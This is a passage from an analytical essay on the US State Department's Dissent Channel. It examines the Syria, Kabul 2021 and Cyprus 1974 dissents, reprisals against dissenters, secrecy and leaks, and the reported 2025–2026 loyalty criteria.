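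Secretary of State John Kerry treated the dissenters far better than Rogers had. NPR (2016) reported that he respected the process and would study their views, and The Washington Times (2016) reported that he called the cable important. He later met about ten of the signers for half an hour. But other officials made clear almost immediately that the cable was unlikely to change the policy. Within days of the leak, Robert Ford, a former ambassador to Syria, wrote in *U.S. Diplomats Are Right on Syria* (Ford, 2016) that the signers were right to urge a review, but he too expected the White House to keep its policy. Obama left office the following January without ordering the strikes.

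The cable brought Kerry an argument he had already made to Obama, who had rejected it. Earlier in 2016, Jeffrey Goldberg had reported in The Atlantic that Kerry had repeatedly asked Obama to fire missiles at particular Syrian government targets to push Assad and his allies toward a negotiated peace, and that Obama had refused. The Reuters report also describes long-standing divisions among Obama's aides.

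The cable's readers may still have learned something from the number of signatures. In *Internal US Memo Critical of Syria Policy Draws 50-plus Signatures* (Dockins and Fatzick, 2016), Ford said that so many were highly unusual, if not unprecedented. When 51 people who work on a subject agree that a policy is failing, that is some evidence that it is. But a president who has heard the case several times from the Secretary of State has probably already taken into account that the experts may agree with it.

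### Unheard or overruled

It is hard to see how the Dissent Channel fails when a president listens to an argument for bombing another country and rejects it. The channel gives officials a way to be heard. If it also gave them a way to prevail, the unelected career staff who signed the Syria cable could have committed the country to a war that Obama, who had won two national elections, had decided against.

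A dissenter is unheard if the decision-maker never learns of the argument or the evidence for it, and overruled if the decision-maker knows both and decides otherwise. By this standard, Obama overruled the Syria dissenters. Whether he read the cable hardly matters, because he knew the proposal and the case for it. His reasons were also public, so the signers could address them.

East Pakistan is harder to classify. Nixon knew about the killings and knew that Blood wanted a condemnation, so he overruled the consulate on the central question. But he heard the recommendation only in a few sentences from Kissinger, who was mocking Blood. Kissinger then withheld the written case, with Secretary of State Rogers's encouragement, and the reply to the dissenters left out much of the real reason for the policy. The objection about elected presidents is weaker here. Nixon had every right to decide that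 China mattered more, but that did not entitle Kissinger and Rogers to choose which of his officials' views he saw.

None of this shows that the dissenters were right. Blood correctly forecast an independent Bangladesh, but Farland made much the same forecast and opposed the consulate's remedy. An American protest might not have stopped the killing, and the approach to China did succeed. On Syria, Donald Trump ordered missile strikes on government targets in 2017 and 2018 after chemical attacks, but the strikes did not bring Assad to a settlement. This is only weak evidence against the signers, because each round of strikes lasted one night, was meant to punish the use of chemical weapons, and came without the diplomatic campaign the signers wanted.

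An obvious fix would be to send dissents about presidential decisions to the President as well. At an average of almost nine messages a year, reading them would not be a burden, although more people might write if they knew the President would read them. This change would have stopped Rogers and Kissinger from settling the matter between themselves on the telephone. It would have done nothing for the Syria signers, and it might not have helped at Kabul in July 2021, where time was short. In 1971 the dissenters would also have needed a reader who knew about China and had no stake in the plan, and it is not clear that anyone in Washington met both conditions.

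## When time is short: the Kabul warning of July 2021

The sixth condition of a working bypass is that all the other steps happen in time, including carrying out the new decision, which can take the longest. A government can issue a statement in a day but needs weeks to fly tens of thousands of people out of a country, so a dissent that arrives in time to change a statement can still be too late for an evacuation.

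The dissent that embassy staff in Kabul sent in July 2021, 33 days before the city fell, is a good test of this condition because several of the others were met. The staff saw the danger and warned of it, their message reached Washington the same day, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had authority over much of what they reportedly asked for.

### From the April decision to the airport bombing

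In February 2020 the Trump administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha that committed the United States to withdraw all its troops from Afghanistan by May 1, 2021. About 2,500 remained when Joe Biden became President. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2024) write in a memorandum on the committee's investigation that top military officials recommended keeping at least that many. Biden decided against it and announced on April 14 that all the troops would leave by September 11, a date he later moved up to August 31. The embassy was to stay open.

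By early July the troops had left Bagram, their main air base, and the Taliban were taking territory quickly. On July 13 a group of embassy staff sent Blinken a cable through the Dissent Channel. Fox News reports 23 signers, while the Washington Free Beacon's *Tony Blinken Tells Congress ‘No One Anticipated’ Taliban Takeover of Afghanistan* gives 26.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the cable on August 19. According to the extract in Political Wire's *Confidential Cable Warned of Afghanistan Collapse* (2021), the signers warned of rapid Taliban gains, the collapse of the Afghan security forces, and the possible fall of Kabul soon after the August 31 deadline. A source quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Diplomats Urged State Dept. to Begin Evacuations From Afghanistan Last Month* (2021) said they also urged the department to begin an airlift and to describe Taliban atrocities in firm, direct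 language. They reportedly wanted faster work on special immigrant visas, which let Afghans who had worked for the United States move there.

The State Department does not appear to have released the cable or its reply. Senators John Thune and Jim Risch introduced a bill to force the release of an unclassified version, according to the Office of Sen. John Thune's *Thune, Risch Lead Effort to Release Afghanistan Dissent Cable* (2022). Darrell Issa, a House Republican, later filed his own bill. In August 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had found classified documents from the withdrawal that might bear on the airport bombing, according to Ariana News' *US Department of War says newly found classified documents could shed light* (2026).

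Every public account of the cable's contents is therefore a summary. Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources or from Republican members of Congress, who read the cable in 2023 after a subpoena and had political reasons to stress how accurate it was. The most important detail for judging Blinken's defense is when the signers expected Kabul to fall, and that comes mainly from the Journal's report.

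On July 14, the day after the cable, the White House announced Operation Allies Refuge, a program of evacuation flights for visa applicants. The department replied to the signers on July 20, according to Issa, who has read both documents and gave the dates to Amu TV, an Afghan broadcaster. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on August 6 and entered Kabul on August 15. President Ashraf Ghani fled that day, and the embassy moved to the airport. On August 26 a suicide bomber at the airport's Abbey Gate killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The last American military aircraft left on August 30.

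The channel's normal reply period of 30 to 60 working days would have been far too long. Thirty working days from July 13 ended on August 24, nine days after Kabul fell. Sixty ended on October 6, so the department could have kept to its timetable and still replied seven weeks after the Taliban took the city and more than five weeks after the last aircraft left.

If Issa's dates are right, the State Department replied within a week, which left 26 days before Kabul fell. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024), Ahmed, who directed the Policy Planning Staff in 2021, said his office tried to answer faster when a subject was urgent. The quick reply depended on officials recognizing the urgency, since the deadline would have let them wait.

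### Whether it reached the Secretary

The cable reached the top of the department. A message of July 13 shows that officials passed the cable the same day to the two Deputy Secretaries, Wendy Sherman and Brian McKeon, and to Victoria Nuland, the Under Secretary for Political Affairs. The sender asked whether the three wanted to give "initial guidance to shape our response". The American Center for Law and Justice, a conservative advocacy group, obtained the message through a records request, and Monaghan (2025) quotes it in *Biden's Failure in Afghanistan*.

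This phrase probably refers to the reply that the rules required the Policy Planning Staff to send, though John Monaghan thinks it shows that the department cared mainly about how the matter would look in the media. A better reason to worry about the message is that McKeon was among the people invited to guide the reply. Blinken had put him in charge of much of the department's planning for the withdrawal, and the signers were reportedly criticizing that planning.

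Blinken has never defended himself by saying the warning didn't reach him. The department said repeatedly that he had seen the cable. In 2021 Senate testimony, which Berndt and Holzer quote, he praised the channel and said he had factored what he read and heard into his thinking and actions. Berndt and Holzer do not link that remark to the Kabul cable. When a House member asked him in December 2024 why he had ignored the cable, he answered that nobody had expected the Afghan government and its forces to "collapse as quickly as they did".

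A direct route to Blinken was valuable because the ordinary route seems to have softened the warnings, as in the invented example of the embassy officer. The evidence is in interview notes from the State Department's after-action review. Republicans quote the notes in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's report (2024) recommending that the House hold Blinken in contempt. Greg Sherman, a senior official in Diplomatic Security, the bureau that protects embassies, said that his bureau's contributions to memoranda for Blinken came out "watered down". A colleague said that "we would see our language had been softened". Embassy staff said that Ambassador Ross Wilson discouraged planning for an emergency evacuation, and that some of them met in secret to plan one anyway.

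These are recollections from people who already knew the outcome, and the committee's Republican majority chose which ones to print. The Democrats accuse the majority of cherry-picking testimony throughout the investigation. But Daniel Smith, the retired ambassador whom Blinken picked to lead the review, also told the committee of a concern that some security warnings had been "more muted than they should have been".

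Blinken had already received some blunt advice. Greg Sherman said he had briefed the Secretary at home and made clear that his bureau was "gravely concerned". The cable added a written warning from a large group of people at the embassy, in their own words and with specific proposals.

### Whether it changed the evacuation

The best evidence that the cable had an effect comes from Ahmed. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that it was "a triggering factor" for his office, partly because it included recommendations the office could act on. His own involvement in Afghanistan "went up precipitously". He asked for briefings on the talks with the Taliban, and his staff contacted some of the signers. Ahmed had reason to present the channel he managed as useful, but his claim was modest. He said the department was paying more attention mainly because the Taliban were advancing and the deadline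 was approaching.

Even a quick reader may need time to learn the subject. Ahmed did not consider himself an expert on Afghanistan. His office mostly handled long-term questions and had no one who covered only that country. In early August he joined a meeting between the American negotiator, Zalmay Khalilzad, and the UN envoy. He then traveled to Doha, where the initial aim was to see whether the Taliban could be kept from entering Kabul, but they were in the city by the time he arrived.

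The evacuation flights are weaker evidence that the cable had an effect. Although the White House announced Operation Allies Refuge the day after the cable, Biden had already said in a speech on July 8 that flights for visa applicants would start that month. The signers may have helped to speed up or enlarge the flights, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they did. Ahmed could discuss the details of the cable only in a classified session.

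Republicans who read the cable say the department ignored it. One of them, Cory Mills, told the Washington Examiner that there was "no course correction" and no serious reassessment of contingency plans (*‘Embarrassing’ Afghan dissent cable showed warnings ignored by Biden administration*, 2023). Michael McCaul, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded after a long investigation that the administration had "the information and opportunity" to plan for the collapse (*Chairman McCaul Releases Historic, Comprehensive Report on Biden-Harris Administration’s Afghanistan Withdrawal*, 2024).

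According to *US Military Warnings of Dire Situation in Afghanistan During Withdrawal Ignored* (2024), the State Department responded that it had planned for an evacuation. It cited McKeon's testimony that State and the Pentagon had held "working level" talks on one, and that the military had sent people to Kabul in July to refine the plans. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee also reports that McKeon and Wilson admitted the department had never planned for an evacuation with the Taliban in control of Kabul.

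These statements are compatible because the department planned for an evacuation, but not for the one it had to carry out. If the summaries of the cable are accurate, the signers warned of a Taliban takeover of Kabul a month before it happened. Officials circulated the cable the same day and answered it within a week, so "ignored" is too strong. The more accurate criticism is that they did not prepare for what it described.

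No one disputes that the department waited until the Taliban reached the capital before asking for a military evacuation. The Democrats date the request to August 15. McCaul has said it came the day after Kabul fell, although according to his own majority's House Foreign Affairs Committee report, Biden ordered the operation on August 15.

### What "no one anticipated" explains

Blinken told the House in 2024 that the collapse was faster than in even the most pessimistic U.S. government assessments, and that according to every intelligence assessment, the Afghan government would hold Kabul through the end of the year. That forecast was wrong by at least four and a half months. According to the Journal's report, the dissenters expected that the city might fall soon after August 31, so they were probably wrong by a few weeks. Blinken may therefore be right that nobody foresaw the fall of Kabul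 in mid-August. If Issa's claim that every prediction in the cable came true covers dates as well as events, it is hard to reconcile with the Journal's report.

This is a poor defense against the charge that the department failed to prepare. A Secretary who believed that Kabul could fall soon after August 31 would have wanted people out before that date, which meant starting in July. An evacuation on that schedule would have been well under way by August 15, so the signers' advice could be useful without getting the date exactly right. The real disagreement was between their forecast and the intelligence assessments, and Blinken had to decide how much weight to give two dozen people in Kabul who were watching the Taliban advance. He could reasonably trust the intelligence agencies more, but he could also have prepared for the possibility that they were wrong.

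There was also a respectable argument against moving faster. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, senior military officers wanted to close the embassy and start the evacuation sooner, but State Department leaders feared that doing so would undermine an already fragile Afghan government. An army has less reason to keep fighting when its main ally's diplomats leave. The Democrats cite Ghani's flight on the day the evacuation began as proof, but it is weak evidence because the Taliban were arriving in Kabul that same day, which was reason enough for him to flee.

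The fear of causing a panic applies mainly to visible measures. Officials could have planned for a Taliban-held city or worked out who would get seats on the aircraft without announcing anything. They could also have dealt with the visas earlier. By May 20 there were 18,000 applicants, and an application took about three years on average. Getting employment records from the Pentagon was a known obstacle, but State did not ask the Pentagon for help until June, and McKeon could not tell the committee why it hadn't asked sooner.

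The dissent sent on July 13 came early enough to support flying visa applicants out before their visas were ready, though 33 days was too short to fix a three-year visa process. The August airlift moved more than 120,000 people in 17 days, about 7,000 a day. The government might not have been able to match that rate in July, since the August operation needed thousands of extra troops and some cooperation from the Taliban. Many Americans in Afghanistan had also been unwilling to leave, despite more than 19 official warnings since March. Still, even a much slower airlift could have moved a large share of the visa applicants by August 15.

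### Whether it could have changed the withdrawal

The cable almost certainly came too late to stop the withdrawal. Biden had announced the withdrawal 90 days earlier, and most of the troops had already left. Reversing the decision would have meant sending soldiers back, and witnesses told the committee that staying would have brought renewed combat with the Taliban. The reported recommendations are about getting people out safely, so the signers may not have been asking Biden to reverse his decision.

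The fourth condition would have been a problem here too, since only the President could reverse the withdrawal. Khalilzad told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Blinken had recommended during the spring review pausing the withdrawal until the Taliban kept its side of the Doha agreement. Like Kerry on Syria, Blinken had already made a case to the President and lost. It is unclear whether Biden saw the dissent. "We got all kinds of cables, all kinds of advice," he said on August 20, and added that the decision was his.

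An earlier dissent would have had a better chance of changing how the department carried out the withdrawal. Diplomatic Security was already worried in the spring, and a cable in May would have left three months to prepare instead of one. A faster reply to the July cable could not have recovered those two months. The staff may have waited because the worst Taliban gains came later, or because they were trying the ordinary routes first, as the channel's rules require.

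After the fall of Kabul, the department tried to start planning for crises earlier. Following a recommendation from its review of the withdrawal, Ahmed began leading senior officials in discussions of unlikely but very damaging events that might happen in the next 6 to 18 months, and checking whether anyone had planned for them. He told the committee that this process would have been useful before the withdrawal, although he thought it would have been hard to set up in a new administration's first days.

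## Reprisal, stigma and the willingness to write

The second condition of a working bypass is that someone who notices an error is willing to report it, since a channel that delivers every message is useless if nobody writes one. About two dozen people at the Kabul embassy signed a warning about their own department's planning, but most people who see a mistake never do anything like that.

A simple rule describes the choice. A person writes when

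p × b > c

where p is the chance that leaders heed the message, b is the value the person places on the change, and c is the expected cost to their career. Suppose an officer values a change in policy at 100 and sees a 5% chance of bringing it about, so that p × b is 5. If the officer also sees a 10% chance of losing a promotion they value at 40, c is 4, and they write. If the risk of losing the promotion doubles to 20%, c rises to 8 and they stay silent. They also stay silent if the chance of success falls from 5% to 3%, even though nobody has threatened them.

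The rule suggests that people will dissent less than they should. If a better policy would save lives in a foreign city, nearly all of the benefit goes to other people, while the officer who writes the dissent bears all the harm to their career. Officers care about other people, and b includes that, but few of us value a stranger's gain as highly as the stranger does. Some dissents that would be well worth sending for the country's sake are therefore not worth it for the officer who would have to send them.

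Some people also write with almost no hope of success, because they would be ashamed not to. The officials in Dhaka who accused their government of "moral bankruptcy" may have been among them. Such people value putting the objection on record for its own sake, which the rule leaves out.

### How much willingness matters

In the invented example with six layers, an unwelcome fact has a 26% chance of reaching the Secretary by the ordinary route. Adding a bypass channel that delivers 95% of the messages people send raises that chance to 30% if there is a 5% chance that anyone writes, and to 61% if there is a 50% chance. If the chance that anyone writes stays at 5%, raising the delivery rate to 100% would add only about a fifth of a percentage point.

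A fact is more likely to be reported if many people know it. If ten people know it and each has an independent 5% chance of writing, the chance that at least one writes is 40%. But people at one embassy may all fear the same ambassador, and each may hope that a colleague will write instead.

The calculation also assumes that people are as willing to write about one unwelcome fact as another. But the facts an ambassador most wants to keep out of cables are often the most dangerous to report, so the channel may add the least information when the ordinary route is working worst. Those facts may also matter most, however, which would raise b.

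### Arthur Purcell in Australia

The public record contains few confirmed reprisals. Bird's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984) gives the fullest account of an early one. In July 1976 Arthur Purcell, a labor officer in Melbourne who reported on unions and strikes, told Ambassador James Hargrove's senior staff that "the Communist tail was not wagging the trade union dog in Australia". His colleagues disagreed. The subject was sensitive because the Australian Labor Party, which had recently lost power, had hinted that it might close an American listening post.

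The following January Purcell submitted his annual labor report. Hargrove held it for more than a month, then forwarded it with a note calling it "tendentious", and the embassy took the unusual step of writing its own labor report. When the embassy refused to forward his work, Purcell began sending it through the Dissent Channel, with as many as a dozen messages in 1977. Hargrove told Washington that this was an improper use of the channel and that Purcell was reluctant "to pursue the political objectives of the Mission".

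That spring Purcell received the lowest performance rating of his career. He used the channel again to protest that his superiors were punishing him for his earlier dissent. Hargrove's successor, Philip Alston, asked the department to transfer Purcell. According to Purcell, Alston also told him he had little chance of winning a fight with an ambassador and his deputy. Purcell retired early at the end of 1977.

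In November 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board still ruled in his favor, finding that his use of the channel was "entirely appropriate under the circumstances" and that his superiors had penalized him for it. The supervisor who rated him had given three examples of bad judgment, but an expert witness thought all three showed good judgment. The Board ordered the poor ratings removed from his file, though by then he had been out of the Service for almost a year.

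Purcell had also asked for letters of reprimand in the files of the officials responsible. The Board refused because neither ambassador was a career officer, so neither had a performance file. *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), adds that the ambassador stayed in office for another three years. This must mean Alston, since Hargrove had already left.

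The Board mentioned Purcell's "somewhat 'angular' personality" and wrote that some supervisors found him stubborn and self-righteous. Reprisal cases are hard to judge because people willing to fight an ambassador are often difficult colleagues in other ways too. Supervisors must be free to say so, but that freedom also lets them punish dissenters by criticizing their temperament.

### The embassy in Dublin

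In January 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the US ambassador to Ireland, recommended a US visa for Gerry Adams, president of Sinn Féin, the party linked to the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Adams had long been ineligible because of the IRA's terrorism. Four of Smith's officers objected through the Dissent Channel, but President Clinton granted the visa.

Two of the four, John Treacy and James Callahan, later complained of reprisals, and a team from the Inspector General's office investigated for a year. The Irish Times' *US reports calls for disciplinary action to be taken against Kennedy Smith* quotes the team's report of December 29, 1995, which found "inescapable evidence of retaliation" by both the ambassador and her deputy. The investigators checked the ambassador's guest lists and confirmed that she had virtually stopped inviting the two men to official events, including some relevant to their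 jobs. They also found repeated retaliatory remarks in the men's performance evaluations.

Smith denied the charges and asked why she would have punished two of the signers but recommended the other two for promotion. That is a fair question, and one possible answer is unrelated to Adams. Callahan ran the consular section, which Smith had been pressing to refuse fewer Irish visa applicants so that Ireland could qualify for visa-free travel. She might have resented him over that dispute alone. But the investigators examined both disputes and still concluded that the dissent had led to reprisals. Sparing two signers is also a weak defense, since a prospective dissenter would not be reassured to learn that half the signers had suffered.

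Secretary of State Warren Christopher sent Smith a letter of reprimand in 1996, more than two years after the dissent. Officials called it a mild form of censure (The Irish Times' *US envoy censured for her handling of complaints by officials*). The White House said Clinton was confident in her service (The Irish Times' *Clinton supports Kennedy Smith*), and she kept her post. The Irish Times' *Diplomats who disagreed with envoy get awards* observed that such a rebuke could not harm a political appointee professionally.

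The two dissenters' careers survived, at least in the short run. According to the Foreign Service Journal's *Dissent in Dublin* issue (1996), Callahan became deputy to the consul general in London, and Treacy, until recently deputy director of an exchanges office at the US Information Agency, was on temporary assignment to the faculty of the National War College. That June, AFSA gave each of them an award for constructive dissent and a $2,500 check.

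By then many officials thought the dissenters had been wrong. The administration credited the visa with helping bring about the IRA's cease-fire of August 1994, and a senior official told the paper that everyone now agreed with the decision. This has no bearing on whether the reprisals were acceptable, because nobody knows in advance which dissents will prove right, and protecting only those would protect hardly anyone.

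Both ambassadors were political appointees whose careers did not depend on the department. The department could correct the victims' files but had little to threaten the offenders with. It could have asked the President to remove them, but in Smith's case the President agreed with her about the visa and stood by her.

### Reprisals that leave no record

The Inspector General's office told POGO in May 2020 that the most recent formal complaints of reprisal for using the channel dated from 2014 and 2015, and that it had not substantiated either. Employees sent about 400 messages between 1972 and 2017, or almost nine a year. Open reprisal appears to be rare, with only a handful of publicly confirmed cases, even if we add at least two other cases of interference with the channel that Bird says reached the Grievance Board in 1979 and 1980.

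The evidence is poor, however. The Inspector General's office does not specifically track whether a reprisal complaint involves the Dissent Channel. An unsubstantiated complaint may be false, or true but impossible to prove. Some people never complain. Bethany Milton, the main author of the 2017 mass dissent over the travel ban, told POGO that she had never felt any reprisal herself but knew someone who she believed had. That person retired quietly instead of fighting.

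The Foreign Service's promotion system makes reprisals easy to conceal. Under its "up or out" rule, officers who are not promoted within a set time must leave. Promotions depend partly on getting good assignments, and officers describe the competition for assignments as opaque and subjective. Joseph Cassidy, a former Foreign Service officer, told POGO that the system's subjectivity made the potential for "stealthy retaliation" significant. A supervisor may be able to hurt a dissenter with just a lukewarm evaluation, or a remark by phone to someone filling a job, without mentioning the dissent or writing anything negative.

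In an invented example, an officer has five chances at promotion before they must leave, each with a 25% chance of success. The officer has a 24% chance of failing all five times. If a reputation as a troublemaker lowers the chance of success to 20% each time, the risk of having to leave rises to 33%. That is a serious harm, but the officer could never prove it. Even without reprisal, three candidates in four fail each time, so one more failure looks like ordinary bad luck.

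Purcell and the Dublin officers won because their superiors had left written evidence. A more careful ambassador would have written bland evaluations and kept inviting them to dinner, leaving little proof of reprisal.

An officer who loses a promotion for good reasons may also sincerely blame an old dissent, and colleagues who hear the story will probably believe it. Because the system is so opaque, people can overestimate c as easily as the department can underestimate it. Publishing outcomes would help, but the Inspector General's report on Dublin, for example, became known only because journalists obtained it.

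The Office of Special Counsel, the federal agency that protects whistleblowers, told POGO that it was "untested" whether the whistleblower statute covers use of a dissent channel. POGO recommends letting people dissent anonymously. Anonymity would reduce the risk for some authors, but not for someone like Purcell, whose message about Melbourne's trade unions could hardly have come from anyone else.

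### A dissent as an admission of failure

Even without reprisals, a dissent can damage its author's reputation. Diplomats persuade people for a living, and the channel's rules reserve it for views that the author could not communicate through ordinary means. A colleague who hears about a dissent may conclude that the author tried and failed to persuade the embassy, or bypassed it without trying. Jonathan Addleton, a former ambassador who used the channel in 2012, told POGO that the more cynical colleagues suspect dissenters of "grandstanding".

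Several officers who spoke to Bird prided themselves on never needing the channel. One of them had written a cable that the embassy's political counselor refused to send. The officer suggested passing it to the ambassador as a memorandum instead, guessing correctly that the ambassador would like it and send it to Washington under his own name. Phil Kaplan, a senior official on the Policy Planning Staff, thought that a good officer could agree on a text with superiors and still get the officer's own views reported.

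This argument has some merit. An officer who wins over an ambassador usually does more for the policy than one who writes an angry cable, and may learn something from the ambassador's objections. But persuasion works only with superiors who are open to it, and Purcell's were not. Officers' views also get softened in the texts they agree on with their superiors.

The stigma also reinforces itself, because when only a few people a year use the channel, each of them looks unusual, which discourages others. Cassidy told POGO that he had advised a colleague not to use it unless "this is the issue of her career", since repeated use makes it easy for others to portray a person as disloyal or unmanageable. That was probably good advice for the colleague, but if everyone follows it, each person will dissent at most once, and someone who sees a mistake early in their career may save their dissent for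 a bigger one.

Ambassadors can make it much safer for their officers to disagree. Thomas Boyatt lost his job as head of the Cyprus office within days of dissenting in 1974, according to Bird, but became an ambassador after Henry Kissinger left the department. He then routinely approved cables he disagreed with, adding a paragraph to explain why, so officers at his embassy rarely needed a dissent channel.

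An administration's attitude toward dissent also seems to affect how often officers use the channel. Bird counts a record 28 dissents in 1977 under President Carter, whose administration had a reputation for welcoming them, and only five in 1983 under President Reagan. Purcell alone may account for twelve of the 28, but the remaining sixteen are still more than three times the 1983 figure. Many officers told Bird that they were afraid to use the channel. Alfred Atherton, then the head of the Foreign Service, suggested instead that officers might be getting their views across in other ways. The number of dissents would fall in either case, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

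### The climate in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the State Department changed its criteria for hiring and promoting Foreign Service officers, according to documents obtained by Fox News. It removed a criterion about diversity, equity and inclusion and made "fidelity" the first of five, ahead of communication, leadership, management and knowledge. Mid-level and senior officers must show fidelity by carrying out government policy with zeal and by "resolving uncertainty on the side of fidelity to one's chain of command".

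A senior official defended the new fidelity criterion as common sense and found it "unbelievable" that the department had not had one before. The official argued that officers represent the country abroad and should be judged on how faithfully they do it. Most diplomats would accept much of this. A government cannot function if its embassies carry out only the policies they like, and an officer can send a dissent about a policy and still defend it loyally to foreign officials.

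The new criterion's wording about uncertainty is more troubling because it tells an officer who thinks a policy may be failing to resolve that doubt in favor of the chain of command, which the Dissent Channel exists to get around. The rules still forbid supervisors to penalize officers for dissenting. But a supervisor who wants to do so can now write that an officer lacks fidelity, without mentioning the dissent, and that judgment is central to the promotion decision. AFSA and the department agreed on the promotion criteria in 1995, according to The Foreign Service Journal, but AFSA has since lost its right to bargain.

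Diplomats appear to have become more cautious. AlterNet's *'Sense of fear'*, a summary of a Politico report, describes "a pervasive sense of fear at many posts", much of it about voicing even basic disagreements over policy. Some diplomats worried that critical analysis would cost them promotions or get them reassigned. *Issue #131* of a reading list for teachers of diplomacy (Gregory, 2025) includes a September 2025 news story whose headline refers to diplomats' reluctance to share "inconvenient truths" with the administration.

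One senior official gave Politico a different reason for silence. The official recalled that during Trump's first term, people would say that something was wrong and that they needed to tell the White House. The official said this no longer happened: "Why would I do that? This administration isn't interested." In terms of the rule, this official has stopped writing because p is close to zero, whatever the value of c, so stronger protection against reprisal would not change the official's mind.

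These accounts are mostly anonymous and come from people who may dislike the administration, and they do not show how much analysis has gone missing. Some people also kept writing, including the ten USAID and State officers who opposed the closure of USAID in 2025. The USAID officers among them were about to lose their agency, so they had less of a career to protect than a State Department officer with fifteen years to go.

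In October 2026 the Washington Sun reported that the department was asking some career diplomats who sought senior assignments how they had voted in the last three presidential elections. According to The Hill's summary of the story, quoted in *Rubio's State Department Illegally Makes Voting for Trump a Promotion Requirement* (Executive Watch, 2026), people who had voted for Trump would be eligible, and officials also looked at campaign donations. The Steady State said the reports described a donation to Democrats as disqualifying. The department has denied the reports.

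If the reports of a political loyalty test at the State Department are true, the test is probably illegal, since federal law bars personnel decisions based on political affiliation. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Demands Investigation Into Reported Political Loyalty Test at State Department* (2026) argues that it could violate both the Foreign Service Act and the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity in government. But The Hill's story summarizes the Sun's reporting, so it does not independently confirm the claim.

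A test of how diplomats had voted would affect their decision to write, even though it would not show whether they had dissented. A diplomat who had voted for Trump three times could still object to one of his policies. But officers who believed that their superiors were choosing people for political loyalty would expect those superiors to read a dissent as disloyalty. Because c is the penalty that a would-be author expects, the reports can discourage dissent even if they are false, at least until an investigation that diplomats trust has cleared the department.

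## Secrecy, leaks and mass-signed cables

Confidentiality should make people more willing to write dissents, because a supervisor who never learns of a dissent cannot punish its author. Yet several of the best-known dissents of the past decade had dozens or hundreds of signatures and ended up in newspapers, and reporters obtained at least one before it was filed.

Private advice gives a leader facts or arguments the leader lacks, and it works just as well if nobody else sees it. A petition shows a leader how many people object, and much of its force comes from the leader knowing that others are watching. The channel's rules suit private advice because they limit a message to a handful of readers and make anyone who reveals it subject to punishment. The rules protect an employee who signs a mass cable from reprisal as much as one who writes alone, but they do not protect an employee who gives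 the cable to a reporter.

### The case for secrecy

Henry Kissinger made the fullest official case for secrecy as Secretary of State. In October 1975 Otis Pike, the chairman of a House committee investigating intelligence failures, demanded a dissent memorandum about Cyprus. Kissinger refused in a letter included in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Intelligence* (1975), a folder of papers on the dispute. He argued that subordinates would give their best advice only if it stayed private, and quoted the Supreme Court's observation that people who expect publicity may "temper candor with a concern for appearances". The quotation comes from the 1974 decision that forced President Nixon to surrender his White House tapes. The Court accepted that leaders need confidential advice, but held that other needs can outweigh that need.

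Kissinger also said he wanted to protect dissenters from Congress. Gurman (2011) recounts that in the 1950s Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies had used diplomats' policy papers as evidence of a communist conspiracy. Kissinger warned that if dissents became public, others would use the channel as "a tool for their own ends". Chas Freeman, a former ambassador to Saudi Arabia, similarly told POGO decades later that people sometimes won't write the truth about politically charged matters if they fear it will come out.

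Secrecy also makes it easier for a leader to give way. A Secretary who changes course after a private memorandum can present the new policy as the department's own idea. After a leak, the same change looks like surrender to the staff, so a Secretary who now agrees with the dissenters may still keep the old policy. Berndt and Holzer warn that leaks can turn the channel into a "political weapon" against dissenters or senior officials.

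These are good reasons for keeping a message private while the decision is open. They weaken once the decision is years old, or when the author is already known and wants the message released. The official who decides whether to release a dissent may also be the one it criticizes, as Kissinger was in 1975.

### Thomas Boyatt and Cyprus

In early 1974 Thomas Boyatt ran the State Department's Cyprus office. About 80% of the island's people were Greek Cypriots, and most of the rest were Turkish Cypriots. Boyatt became convinced that the military junta in Greece was planning to overthrow the island's president, Archbishop Makarios, and that Turkey would invade if it did. He drafted a cable instructing the American ambassador in Athens to warn the junta's leader, General Ioannidis, in person.

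The cable took months to leave Washington. As Boyatt recalled in *Ambassador Thomas D. Boyatt* (1998), the transcript of a talk to younger diplomats, his superiors kept making him soften it because nobody wanted to offend the Greek government. The ambassador then rejected the instruction. When another version went out in July, the ambassador was about to go on leave. His deputy passed it to the embassy's political counselor, who delivered the warning to a bishop said to be close to the military. The coup came on July 15, and Turkey invaded within days.

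Boyatt's formal dissent, dated August 9, came after the disaster he had predicted. It criticized the department's handling of the crisis and, by his account, urged Kissinger to keep the Turkish army inside the area it had already taken. The army soon advanced beyond it and occupied about a third of the island. Kissinger removed Boyatt from his job.

The Policy Planning Staff replied four months later, on December 9. According to the text published by the National Security Archive, the Staff wrote that the Secretary "has had the opportunity to consider" the memorandum. The Staff did not quite say that he had read it, and Boyatt was never sure that he had. The department kept the reply from the public for 43 years and released only part of it in January 2018.

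Pike's committee learned of the memorandum while questioning Boyatt, and voted 9–2 to subpoena it, according to Time. Kissinger offered to testify himself and to supply a summary, without names, of all the contrary advice he had received. Pike answered that "there is no such thing as a 'full summary'" and that the best evidence of what Boyatt had said was what Boyatt had written.

Kissinger then offered an "amalgamation" that would contain every word of the memorandum but mix its paragraphs with those of other documents, without showing who had written what. Pike replied that by this standard the department could comply by sending the committee a dictionary. According to Gurman, Pike also complained that a reader could not tell whether a view came from "the doorman or the ambassador". This objection was serious because the committee was investigating why warnings had failed, and a warning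 from the head of the Cyprus office ought to have counted for more than one from someone who had never worked on the island.

The committee accepted the amalgamation anyway, by 8 votes to 5. It insisted on a sworn statement that the amalgamation contained the whole memorandum, and Boyatt himself provided one. He later described the amalgamation as his memorandum cut into pieces and mixed with "other drivel" that the Policy Planning Staff had made up to disguise it. His two accounts can both be true, since the amalgamation could include all of his words and still obscure his argument.

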